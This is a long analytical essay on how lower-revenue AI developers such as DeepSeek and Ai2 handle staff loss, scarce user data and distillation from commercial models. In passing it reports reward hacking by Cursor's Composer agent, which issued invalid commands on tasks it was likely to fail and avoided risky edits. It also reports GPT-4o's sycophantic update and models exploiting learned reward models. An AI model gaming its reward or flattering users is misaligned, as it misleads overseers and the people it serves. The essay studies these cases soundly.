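Liang argued to investors in May 2026 that pay matters less than it seems, because even salaries of $100 million are small beside the cost of compute. That is true of the largest companies. Fifty researchers at $50 million a year would cost Meta $2.5 billion, about 3.5% of its planned capital spending for 2025. It is much less true of small developers, and those with the fewest chips have the most trouble matching rivals' pay. At $200,000 each, DeepSeek's roughly 300 employees would cost $60 million a year, a third of what it spent on infrastructure in 2025 but only about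 2% at its 2026 pace. At the same rate, Ai2's 200 staff would cost $40 million a year, more than the yearly value of the award.

Ai2 lost core members of the team that built its OLMo models to Microsoft. By May 2026 at least ten former Ai2 staff had moved there, including Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld, GeekWire reported. They joined an organisation run by Suleyman, whose own team Microsoft had hired from Inflection two years earlier. According to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), by August Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leading Microsoft's Superintelligence team and planning its own frontier models.

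Ten people out of 200 is a small loss, but they knew how to train OLMo. Lambert, who left Ai2 a little later, does not blame those who go to industry and says that some feel they cannot refuse the offers, for their families' sake. Farhadi had wanted to work at a scale that Ai2 could not afford, so money was probably not the only attraction. Lambert also says he was able to rise because more senior scientists had moved to closed companies and left room for newcomers. A non-profit can keep training new people this way, but it will lose many of them once they are skilled.

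DeepSeek lost people too, but mostly before it had investors. 冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业* ("Nobody from DeepSeek starts a company"), lists four departures between November 2025 and April 2026. Luo Fuli went to run Xiaomi's AI laboratory, Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent, Ruan Chong became chief scientist of the self-driving company DeepRoute, and Guo Daya, the first-named author of the R1 paper, joined ByteDance. 冯 has heard of very few departures since the first funding round in June. If so, the September report that rivals had hired away DeepSeek's researchers may describe these earlier moves, and the options that came with the round worked better than that report suggests.

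At a valuation of 500 billion yuan, options on one ten-thousandth of DeepSeek cover shares worth 50 million yuan, or two and a half years of the highest pay in China. The employee must still pay to buy the shares. Liang also asked investors not to hire his staff away, and 冯 suggests that anyone who now owns part of the company has little reason to try. Ai2 is a charity and can offer neither shares nor options. DeepSeek used capital rather than revenue to keep its staff, but that capital came from investors who expect the company's value to rise.

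Companies with high revenue lose researchers too. ByteDance is one of the richest companies in China, but nearly 70 specialists left Seed, its main AI model team, within a year, according to ChinaTechNews. About 30 of them went to Tencent. They left despite high pay and plenty of chips, though Seed is much larger than DeepSeek's research team, so its rate of loss may not be higher than DeepSeek's.

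DeepSeek now has to keep its team together while it grows quickly. In June 2026 it said it wanted to at least double every department (Hale, 2026, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*). The roughly 150 jobs it advertised in September were all for engineers, with none in research (Tao, 2026, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*). They required two to ten years' experience, although DeepSeek had succeeded with beginners. Until then its researchers had worked directly under Liang, with half their time free for their own projects, but he admitted to investors that some departments would need a formal structure.

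### Liang's case that the talent gap is a compute gap

Liang told investors that he would certainly build AGI if he could keep his team together, and that any other shortage would delay DeepSeek by six months or a year at most. In the transcript published by 华尔街见闻, he also denies that American laboratories have better people to begin with, saying that Chinese researchers who stayed at home are as able as those who went abroad. He attributes the difference in talent to compute, because researchers learn by running experiments and DeepSeek has fewer chips to run them on. He also expects any shortage of researchers to pass, because companies can train new ones quickly.

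DeepSeek's history gives his view some support. The company hired recent graduates and gave them free use of a large cluster, and within about two years they had built R1. Farhadi's move to Microsoft also suggests that access to chips attracts researchers as well as helping them learn.

Meta's researchers had plenty of chips to practice on, yet Llama 4 fell behind a model from a company with a fraction of Meta's compute. This is an obvious objection to the idea that such practice makes researchers good. Falcon 180B and Apertus also used more compute for their final training runs than DeepSeek V3 did, with worse results. Liang could answer that these two public projects had few chances to experiment, but Meta had plenty.

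According to the Hoover Institution's figures, the 80 DeepSeek authors who had worked or studied in the United States averaged 4,108 citations, more than any other group. American universities may have given them training that DeepSeek's compute could not replace, but the universities may also have picked the strongest applicants.

Liang's two claims are also hard to reconcile. If companies can train new researchers quickly, losing some should not be DeepSeek's greatest risk. It would be the greatest risk only if the value lay in what a particular group had learned to do together, which a rival cannot get by buying chips. Liang says something close to this when he tells investors that DeepSeek's people are ordinary and that its advantage is in how they cooperate.

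In 2024 he gave nearly the opposite diagnosis. He told Yu that China had enough capital but lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. If more investment produced more innovation, he said, big companies would already have monopolised it. He was talking about companies such as ByteDance and Tencent, which had money but, in his view, did not use it to invent anything. By 2026 he was comparing DeepSeek with American laboratories that were well organised and also had far more chips, so he may have been right both times. But in 2026 he was also speaking to people whose money he intended to spend on chips, and they were more likely to provide it if DeepSeek lacked compute than if it lacked good management.

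## What mass user data adds, and what can replace it

Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek lagged because of a shortage of compute, but that it was also short of high-quality labelled data. The leading American laboratories buy a great deal of such data and also have records of how customers use their models. A developer with few customers has to get the same information elsewhere, and the size of its disadvantage depends on how useful those records are for training.

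### Four kinds of user data

A developer can use conversations to learn what people ask for and choose the mix of tasks to train on. It can also search each user reply for signs that the chatbot's previous answer failed. For example, a request to label the y-axis of a plot indicates that the first plot lacked a label.

Users deliberately judge answers when they click thumbs up or thumbs down, or pick the better of two. The developer can use these judgments, like those of paid annotators, to train the reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

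Accept-or-reject signals come from people's ordinary use of a product. For example, when a programmer keeps a suggested line of code or types over it, the software records the choice. These signals are plentiful because users don't have to stop to give an opinion.

Records of long agent tasks include everything a model did over minutes or hours, such as the files it read, the commands it ran and the edits it made. They are much rarer than clicks, but each one also shows whether the person kept the result of the whole task.

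### From a keystroke to a new model

Cursor sells a code editor with AI models built in. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company uses these key presses to train the model.

Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

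0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show no suggestion when p is lower. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion. Otherwise the model could get the same reward for completing one word as for writing a whole function.

Cursor then adjusts the model's parameters with a policy gradient method. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the model makes suggestion a when the code is in state s, and let R be the reward. The change in parameters that raises the average reward fastest is the average, over all suggestions, of

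R × ∇ log π(a|s)

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(a|s) makes that suggestion more likely. The method moves them in that direction after an acceptance and a third as far in the opposite direction after a rejection.

The formula holds only for suggestions from the current model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to its users and collect fresh responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million in that time.

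The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from interrupting them less. A developer without users could not have applied this method, because it needs millions of reactions to a model that is a few hours old.

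Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its agent for longer programming tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the reward reflects how users respond to the agent's work, and each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens. In a test against the previous version, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

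Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded records in which the agent had issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both behaviors and corrected the reward.

Gains of two or three percent matter to a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day, but most of Composer's ability came from sources other than user data. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated programming environments, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that versions 2 and 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, a strong open-weight model from Moonshot.

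### What votes from Chatbot Arena added

Meta's special version of Llama 4 took second place on LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. Companies whose models appear there can collect visitors' questions and votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how useful this data is for training. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Canadian company Cohere, which differed only in the share of training examples drawn from the Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, code, mathematics and multilingual tasks.

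They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate but did not raise its MMLU score. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the Arena without becoming better in general. MMLU is a hard test of general improvement, because a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining and extra conversations are unlikely to add much. The model did learn what kinds of question Arena visitors ask and what kinds of answer win, and a company would like to know the same things about its own customers.

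The experiment also used little data. Each version trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, about 166,000 examples in all, so even the version with 70% Arena data used at most about 116,000 examples from the Arena. A modest free service could collect that many.

The Arena has not shared its data evenly. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 41 fully open models together received 8.9%. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and has complained about its rules. The researchers trained only three versions of their model and did not try to tune them, so the true effect of training on Arena data could be larger.

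### How much ordinary conversations reveal

Researchers who study user feedback often rely on WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations. Users shared these conversations in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models.

Most of those records contain no opinion of the model's answers. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Meta, used different categories and also counted first requests. It found that 26.5% of all user messages repeated a request with some feedback, and 1.25% were praise.

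Praise from users is rare and can mislead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that users often praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Complaints can mislead too, since people object when a model rightly refuses. Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints among their 186,000 training examples and relabelled them. After this change to 0.3% of the labels, their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. But on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful answer, its accuracy fell from 97% to 72%.

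Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints make good training material. They took 20,000 WildChat conversations in which the user had complained and had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, write a better answer to the original request. In one version GPT-4o mini was given the complaint, and in another it answered from scratch. The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral 7B, on the new answers, and did the same with randomly chosen conversations for comparison.

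| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations, new answers from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Conversations with complaints, new answers from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Conversations with complaints, answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations, but lowered them on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

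In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the AI judges that researchers use to score such experiments. They had a large model and a small one revise 1,000 answers that real users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. The large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it. The small model fixed it in 53% with the criticism and 26% without it.

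In cases where only the revision that used the criticism had fixed the problem, an AI judge that had not seen the criticism preferred the fixed answer 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. If judges are this unreliable, a benchmark that relies on them can record a real improvement as a loss.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks from these figures. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another AI judge to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem, and it agreed with human checkers only a little more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). It agreed much better, at 0.81, on errors the researchers had planted, and criticism helped there too. They also tested whether feedback helps a model revise one answer, which is easier than training it to answer better next time. About half of the real criticisms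 applied only to the person who made them, such as someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan.

Other researchers have trained models on WildChat with better results. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on material derived from it, and the model followed instructions better than those trained with the comparison methods. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports gains on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without losses elsewhere. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model only on data from WildChat users, and it matched or beat models trained on paid annotators' comparisons on several tests. It trailed them on RewardBench, where it scored 86.0% and the best of them scored 95.1%.

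On balance, ordinary conversations contain a useful signal, but extracting it takes careful filtering. These researchers all used small models and a public dataset, so a developer with no users could have done the same.

### When ratings made a model worse

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

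The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the new reward probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

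Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured the same short-term approval that the new reward had encouraged.

Having many users also helped OpenAI find the mistake. It watched early use and feedback over the weekend after the release, and the mistake was clear by Sunday. A developer that relied on paid annotators might never have made it, but if it had, it would probably have taken longer to notice.

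### The argument for a mass audience

People who believe a developer needs mass use can accept all of this and reply that noise averages out in a large enough sample. They argue that much valuable work has no answer a computer can check, so only the person who needed the work can judge whether it was done well. They add that many requests are unusual, and only a developer with a huge number of users sees enough of each kind to learn from it.

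The effect of user data has been measured in web search, where companies have long used people's clicks to improve results. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz ran the same 5,000 searches repeatedly with the same algorithm but different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to all of it. Assessors rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

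For popular searches, Cliqz needed about 20% of its data to produce results about as good as Google's. For rare searches, which made up 74% of traffic, Cliqz's results were still improving when it used all its data, but they remained much worse than Google's. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

A larger search engine seems to have less to gain. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Microsoft's internal records to estimate how much Google's click data would improve Bing. They predict that the share of searches in which people click on a result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. The relationship they found is logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds the same small amount. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

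*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) studied a smaller Chinese search engine that built its search suggestions partly from the market leader's. When it lost access to them for a randomly chosen group of users, clicks on its suggestions fell by 4.6%. Klein and colleagues cite this as evidence that the leader's data is valuable, but the smaller company also kept most of its clicks on suggestions without that data.

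The results are compatible because, under a logarithmic relationship, a company gains as much by going from one million searches to two million as by going from one billion to two billion. Cliqz was near the start of the curve and Bing was far along it. If AI models follow a similar curve, early users are worth far more than later ones, and a developer with a modest audience gets much of the benefit of a large one.

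Chatbots may need even less data than search engines for rare requests, because a language model that learns from one conversation also changes how it answers others, while clicks on one search mostly help with that search and close variants of it. But the variety of people supplying the data seems to matter. Peng and colleagues found that reward models did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people. Having few, similar users may therefore be a greater handicap than having few conversations.

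### Rewards that a computer can check

DeepSeek trained R1 without a mass audience by relying on tasks that a computer can grade. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward for R1-Zero, R1's experimental predecessor, as the sum of an accuracy score and a format score. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could check it. A compiler and tests checked its code. The format score rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning inside special markers.

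This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer can mark millions of attempts at little cost, and the marks don't depend on who asked the question. They are also nearly always right, so the developer can train the model on them for a long time without teaching it bad habits.

A reward model trained on human preferences is less reliable. Its score for an answer is in effect

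score = true quality + error

Reinforcement learning favours the answers that score highest. The top scorer among a few attempts is usually a good answer, but as attempts grow into the millions, it is increasingly likely to be one whose score is much too high, perhaps because it is long, confident or flattering. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

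No simple rule can score a letter of condolence or a business plan, and two people may want different things from the same request. DeepSeek therefore could not train all of R1 with such rules. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, explains that the last stage of R1's training added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. By then the model's reasoning was strong enough to withstand them. The preferences behind those rewards still had to come from users, annotators or another AI model.

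R1 is good evidence that a developer can approach the frontier in mathematics and programming without mass user data, but weaker evidence for everything else. Training tasks that a computer can check also have to resemble real work. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on competition mathematics but fell well behind it on CAISI's private test of translating programs, even though a computer can mark both. DeepSeek may have had plenty of competition problems to train on but too few realistic programming tasks.

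### Data that developers buy, borrow or simulate

Public conversation datasets are the cheapest substitute for having users. WildChat is free to developers, although its creators had to pay to give people free access to GPT models. But many of its conversations are with GPT models from 2023, and Liu and colleagues note a lack of records from newer models. Jin and colleagues found no public dataset of real people working through complex reasoning problems with a model.

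Jin and colleagues simulated such users to point out the faulty step in each of 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, without giving the right answer. Training on the corrected solutions raised the model's average accuracy on four tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulation still relied on human annotators, who had marked the solutions step by step for an earlier project.

Simulated environments work best for programming, where a developer can give an agent a copy of a real project, let it run commands and test the result. Jackson and colleagues credit such environments with much of the success of coding models, but say the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Real users change their minds, leave things out and object to code that passes every test.

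AI judges can also stand in for people, but they may be less accurate where human feedback is most useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked the large model to choose between a corrected answer and an uncorrected one. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix by itself, and 72.2% of the time on problems it could fix only with feedback. A developer that replaces human feedback with a model's judgment should expect more mistakes on problems the model can't yet fix by itself.

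A developer's own staff can serve as users, particularly of programming tools. Cursor made its internal benchmark from requests its engineers and researchers had given to agents, and wrote a best solution for each by hand. Liang told investors that DeepSeek's first aim for its next model is to make it useful to the company's own staff, who can then build the one after it faster. He thought a model that was good for DeepSeek would probably be good for others too.

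That is plausible for programming and AI research, but 300 people in one company cannot substitute for lawyers, nurses or schoolchildren. They also cannot produce the tens of millions of requests that Cursor's Tab model handles between updates. Staff are better suited to writing test tasks and judging long pieces of work, where a few careful judgments are more useful than many clicks.

Paid annotation can cover almost any kind of task, but it is expensive. Liang said that high-end annotation costs as much in China as in the United States, and that DeepSeek could not afford to buy it on the American scale. DeepSeek was starting with the cheaper kinds of data. In Momentum Works' translation, Liang said the people then labelling data included "half of our core researchers, our most important people".

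If half of DeepSeek's roughly 300 employees did nothing but label data, at $200,000 each, their pay would total $30 million a year, more than four times the company's 2025 revenue. Liang probably meant something looser. The larger loss may be the research these people would otherwise have done, especially for a company that says its advantage lies in new ideas. But difficult work needs expert labelers, and DeepSeek's researchers were at least experts in programming and mathematics.

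Later in the talk, an investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on post-training after the funding round. Liang said it would, but that annotation was limited mainly by time rather than money. DeepSeek already had enough capital to expand as fast as possible, Liang said, but Chinese developers had worked seriously on the problem for only about half a year. This seems to conflict with Liang's earlier remark that labelling was too expensive. Both could be true if DeepSeek could not afford to match what American laboratories had spent over several years, but could afford all the good annotation it could organise in one year. Liang expected Chinese developers to have the problem fairly well under control by about May 2027.

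## Learning from the outputs of commercial models

Liang Wenfeng could not afford expert annotation on the American scale, but a strong model can write similar material for very little. A worked answer that takes an expert half an hour costs $25 at $50 an hour. A 2,000-token answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs 5 cents at $25 per million output tokens. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, therefore gives a developer without customers cheap access to what other companies' models have learned from customers and annotators.

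### How distillation works

Suppose the stronger model, the teacher, gives probability qₖ to each possible next token k, and the model in training, the student, gives it pₖ. The student's loss at that position is

loss = −Σ qₖ log pₖ

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher gives 70% to "so" and 30% to "therefore", the student can learn both numbers from a single example.

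Companies that sell access to a model usually return only the finished text. The student is then trained on the one word the teacher produced, such as "so" or "therefore", and its loss is −log p for that word, as in pretraining. Over many examples, this averages out to the same loss as training on the teacher's full probabilities, but it takes more examples. Only the teacher's owner, or someone who has downloaded an open-weight teacher, can see those probabilities in full.

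A developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers, instead of having people compare them, or to write new problems for reinforcement learning.

### What the student picks up

DeepSeek trained smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta to imitate about 800,000 examples written by R1. For comparison, it trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no examples from R1. The scores in the table come from *DeepSeek-R1* and cover AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

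| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Imitating R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Imitating R1 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Imitating R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| R1 | Its own reinforcement learning and later stages | 79.8% | 71.5% |

Imitating R1 raised the 32-billion-parameter model's mathematics score to nine-tenths of R1's, far higher than trial and error did. The smallest model also learned to write long chains of reasoning as R1 does, but it lacked R1's knowledge, and its science score was not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four choices.

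Models learn facts mostly in pretraining. Between the experimental R1-Zero and the finished R1, DeepSeek added training on written answers and on preferences. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%, but the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, barely changed, from 30.3% to 30.1%. Teaching facts through distillation is possible but would take an enormous number of examples. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, while 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each would total 4 billion, or 0.03% of that.

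Distillation also cannot teach an ability the teacher lacks. A developer that relied on it alone would always trail the teacher by at least the time needed to collect answers, train on them and test the result. DeepSeek concluded from its experiment that distillation is cheap and effective, but surpassing the best existing models probably takes a stronger pretrained model and more reinforcement learning.

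Even small amounts of data can be useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

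### What Ai2 borrowed

Ai2 publishes its post-training data, so outsiders can estimate how much of it came from commercial models. The mix for the first OLMo 2 models, released in November 2024, has 939,344 examples. Ai2 had GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 285,000 of them (30%), mostly mathematics problems with their solutions. Another 100,000 are conversations between real users and GPT-4 from the WildChat collection. Together these make up 41% of the mix, and the full share with commercial models' output is higher because GPT-4 also helped write some of the public datasets in the mix.

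At $25 each, experts would have charged about $9.6 million for those 385,000 answers, more than three times what Ai2 spent on compute for Olmo 3. At 5 cents each, the answers would have cost less than $20,000. Ai2 also had GPT-4o grade the answers used for preference training.

Ai2 used mainly open-weight models as teachers for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. It first trained the model on more than two million examples, many with reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's QwQ 32B. It then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, taking the better one from Qwen3 32B and the worse one from the smaller Qwen3 8B. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B also scored the model's answers to general questions, which no program could check.

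This affects how to interpret Ai2's comparisons with Alibaba. Olmo 3 came close to Qwen3 32B with far less pretraining, but Qwen models had written or graded much of its post-training data. The $2.75 million that Ai2 reported excludes whatever Alibaba and DeepSeek spent on the teacher models. Ai2 was open about all of this, and its efficient pretraining is still its own achievement.

### The charges against Chinese developers

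The University of Michigan's *Unpacking DeepSeek* explains that distillation is normal practice when the teacher model's licence allows it. The dispute over Chinese developers is about outputs they allegedly took without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without its consent. Anthropic also doesn't offer its models commercially in China.

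Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's requests sought step-by-step reasoning, grades for use in reinforcement learning, and politically acceptable answers to questions that Chinese censors would object to. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts making these requests to particular DeepSeek researchers.

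OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives the same month, alleging that DeepSeek had repeatedly tried to distil leading American models, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

In September, Anthropic reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and accused seven Chinese developers. The report's observation periods differ, so the table also gives daily averages.

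| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two developers are MiniMax and SenseTime. Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept records of the exchanges for training. If so, they were combining their own user data with Claude's outputs, which a developer without customers could not do.

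DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, so the 12.1 million exchanges from July cannot have helped to train it. Anthropic's only count from before that release is 150,000 exchanges, about a fifth as many examples as R1 generated to train the models distilled from it. That is enough to influence post-training, though DeepSeek may also have used exchanges that Anthropic did not detect, or outputs from other companies' models.

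On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also say DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure for V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

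The agencies' case is weakest on R1. They name twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of these, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. If so, the list is weak evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original R1, which came within months of the frontier in January 2025. The list also omits o1, the obvious model to distill for reasoning at the time.

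### The replies

None of the three developers that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the charges. China's Ministry of Commerce answered the September advisory the next day, calling the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said some of them had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, AsiaOne reports.

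Some American companies also objected to the campaign against distillation. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a joint letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. The letter urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised access to data. These companies all had an interest in open models, just as Anthropic and OpenAI had an interest in stopping rivals from copying their models. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin Global that the accusers had lobbied politicians instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

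DeepSeek gives its fullest statement in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The company says it trained V3's base model, the version before post-training, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without synthetic data. It says some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

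*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) asked R1 about its own development after a science-fiction story about an imaginary AI, and R1 answered that OpenAI had developed it. Text from OpenAI's models had evidently entered R1's training data, but the answer cannot show whether DeepSeek requested that text from the models or found it on the web.

R1's non-reasoning examples came from V3's post-training data, and DeepSeek hasn't said whether those examples included outputs from American models. Even if they did, its statement about the base model and its assurance about reasoning examples could both be true.

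### How much of the gap distillation closed

An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it just one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reports. Anthropic said in February that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

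EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges a developer collects seems to be a poor guide to the quality of its models. From May to July, Alibaba collected more than six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, but Moonshot had the best open-weight model in December. The comparison is rough because Anthropic sees only traffic to its own models, and a few well-chosen exchanges may be more useful for training than many repetitive ones.

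Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation from fewer exchanges than these developers had collected brought significant gains in programming, agent tasks and reasoning. It also found that better reasoning carried over to fields that the exchanges hardly covered. Anthropic has published no scores from this research, but the second finding fits DeepSeek's experiment, in which student models trained on R1's answers did better on science questions as well as mathematics.

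Still, distillation cannot replace a developer's own compute. The student model must already be well pretrained, and Reuters notes that the process cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Epoch AI took distillation into account when it judged that followers probably cannot close a tenfold gap in compute. It seems most likely that distillation has shortened the followers' lag, especially in post-training, while most of a model's knowledge still comes from its own pretraining.

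A better test may be under way. In October Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. If the American official is right, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. But the new American rule on rented chips took effect in November, so if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

### Research, weights and software

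Developers without much revenue also use other companies' work in ways that nobody disputes. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017. DeepSeek's first language models closely followed the design of Meta's Llama. PyTorch, the free software most developers use to train their models, began at Meta. Advertising paid for much of this research.

A developer can avoid the whole cost of pretraining by starting from a model with open weights, as Cursor did when it built Composer on Kimi K2.5. This doesn't show that the developer could have pretrained a model of the same quality.

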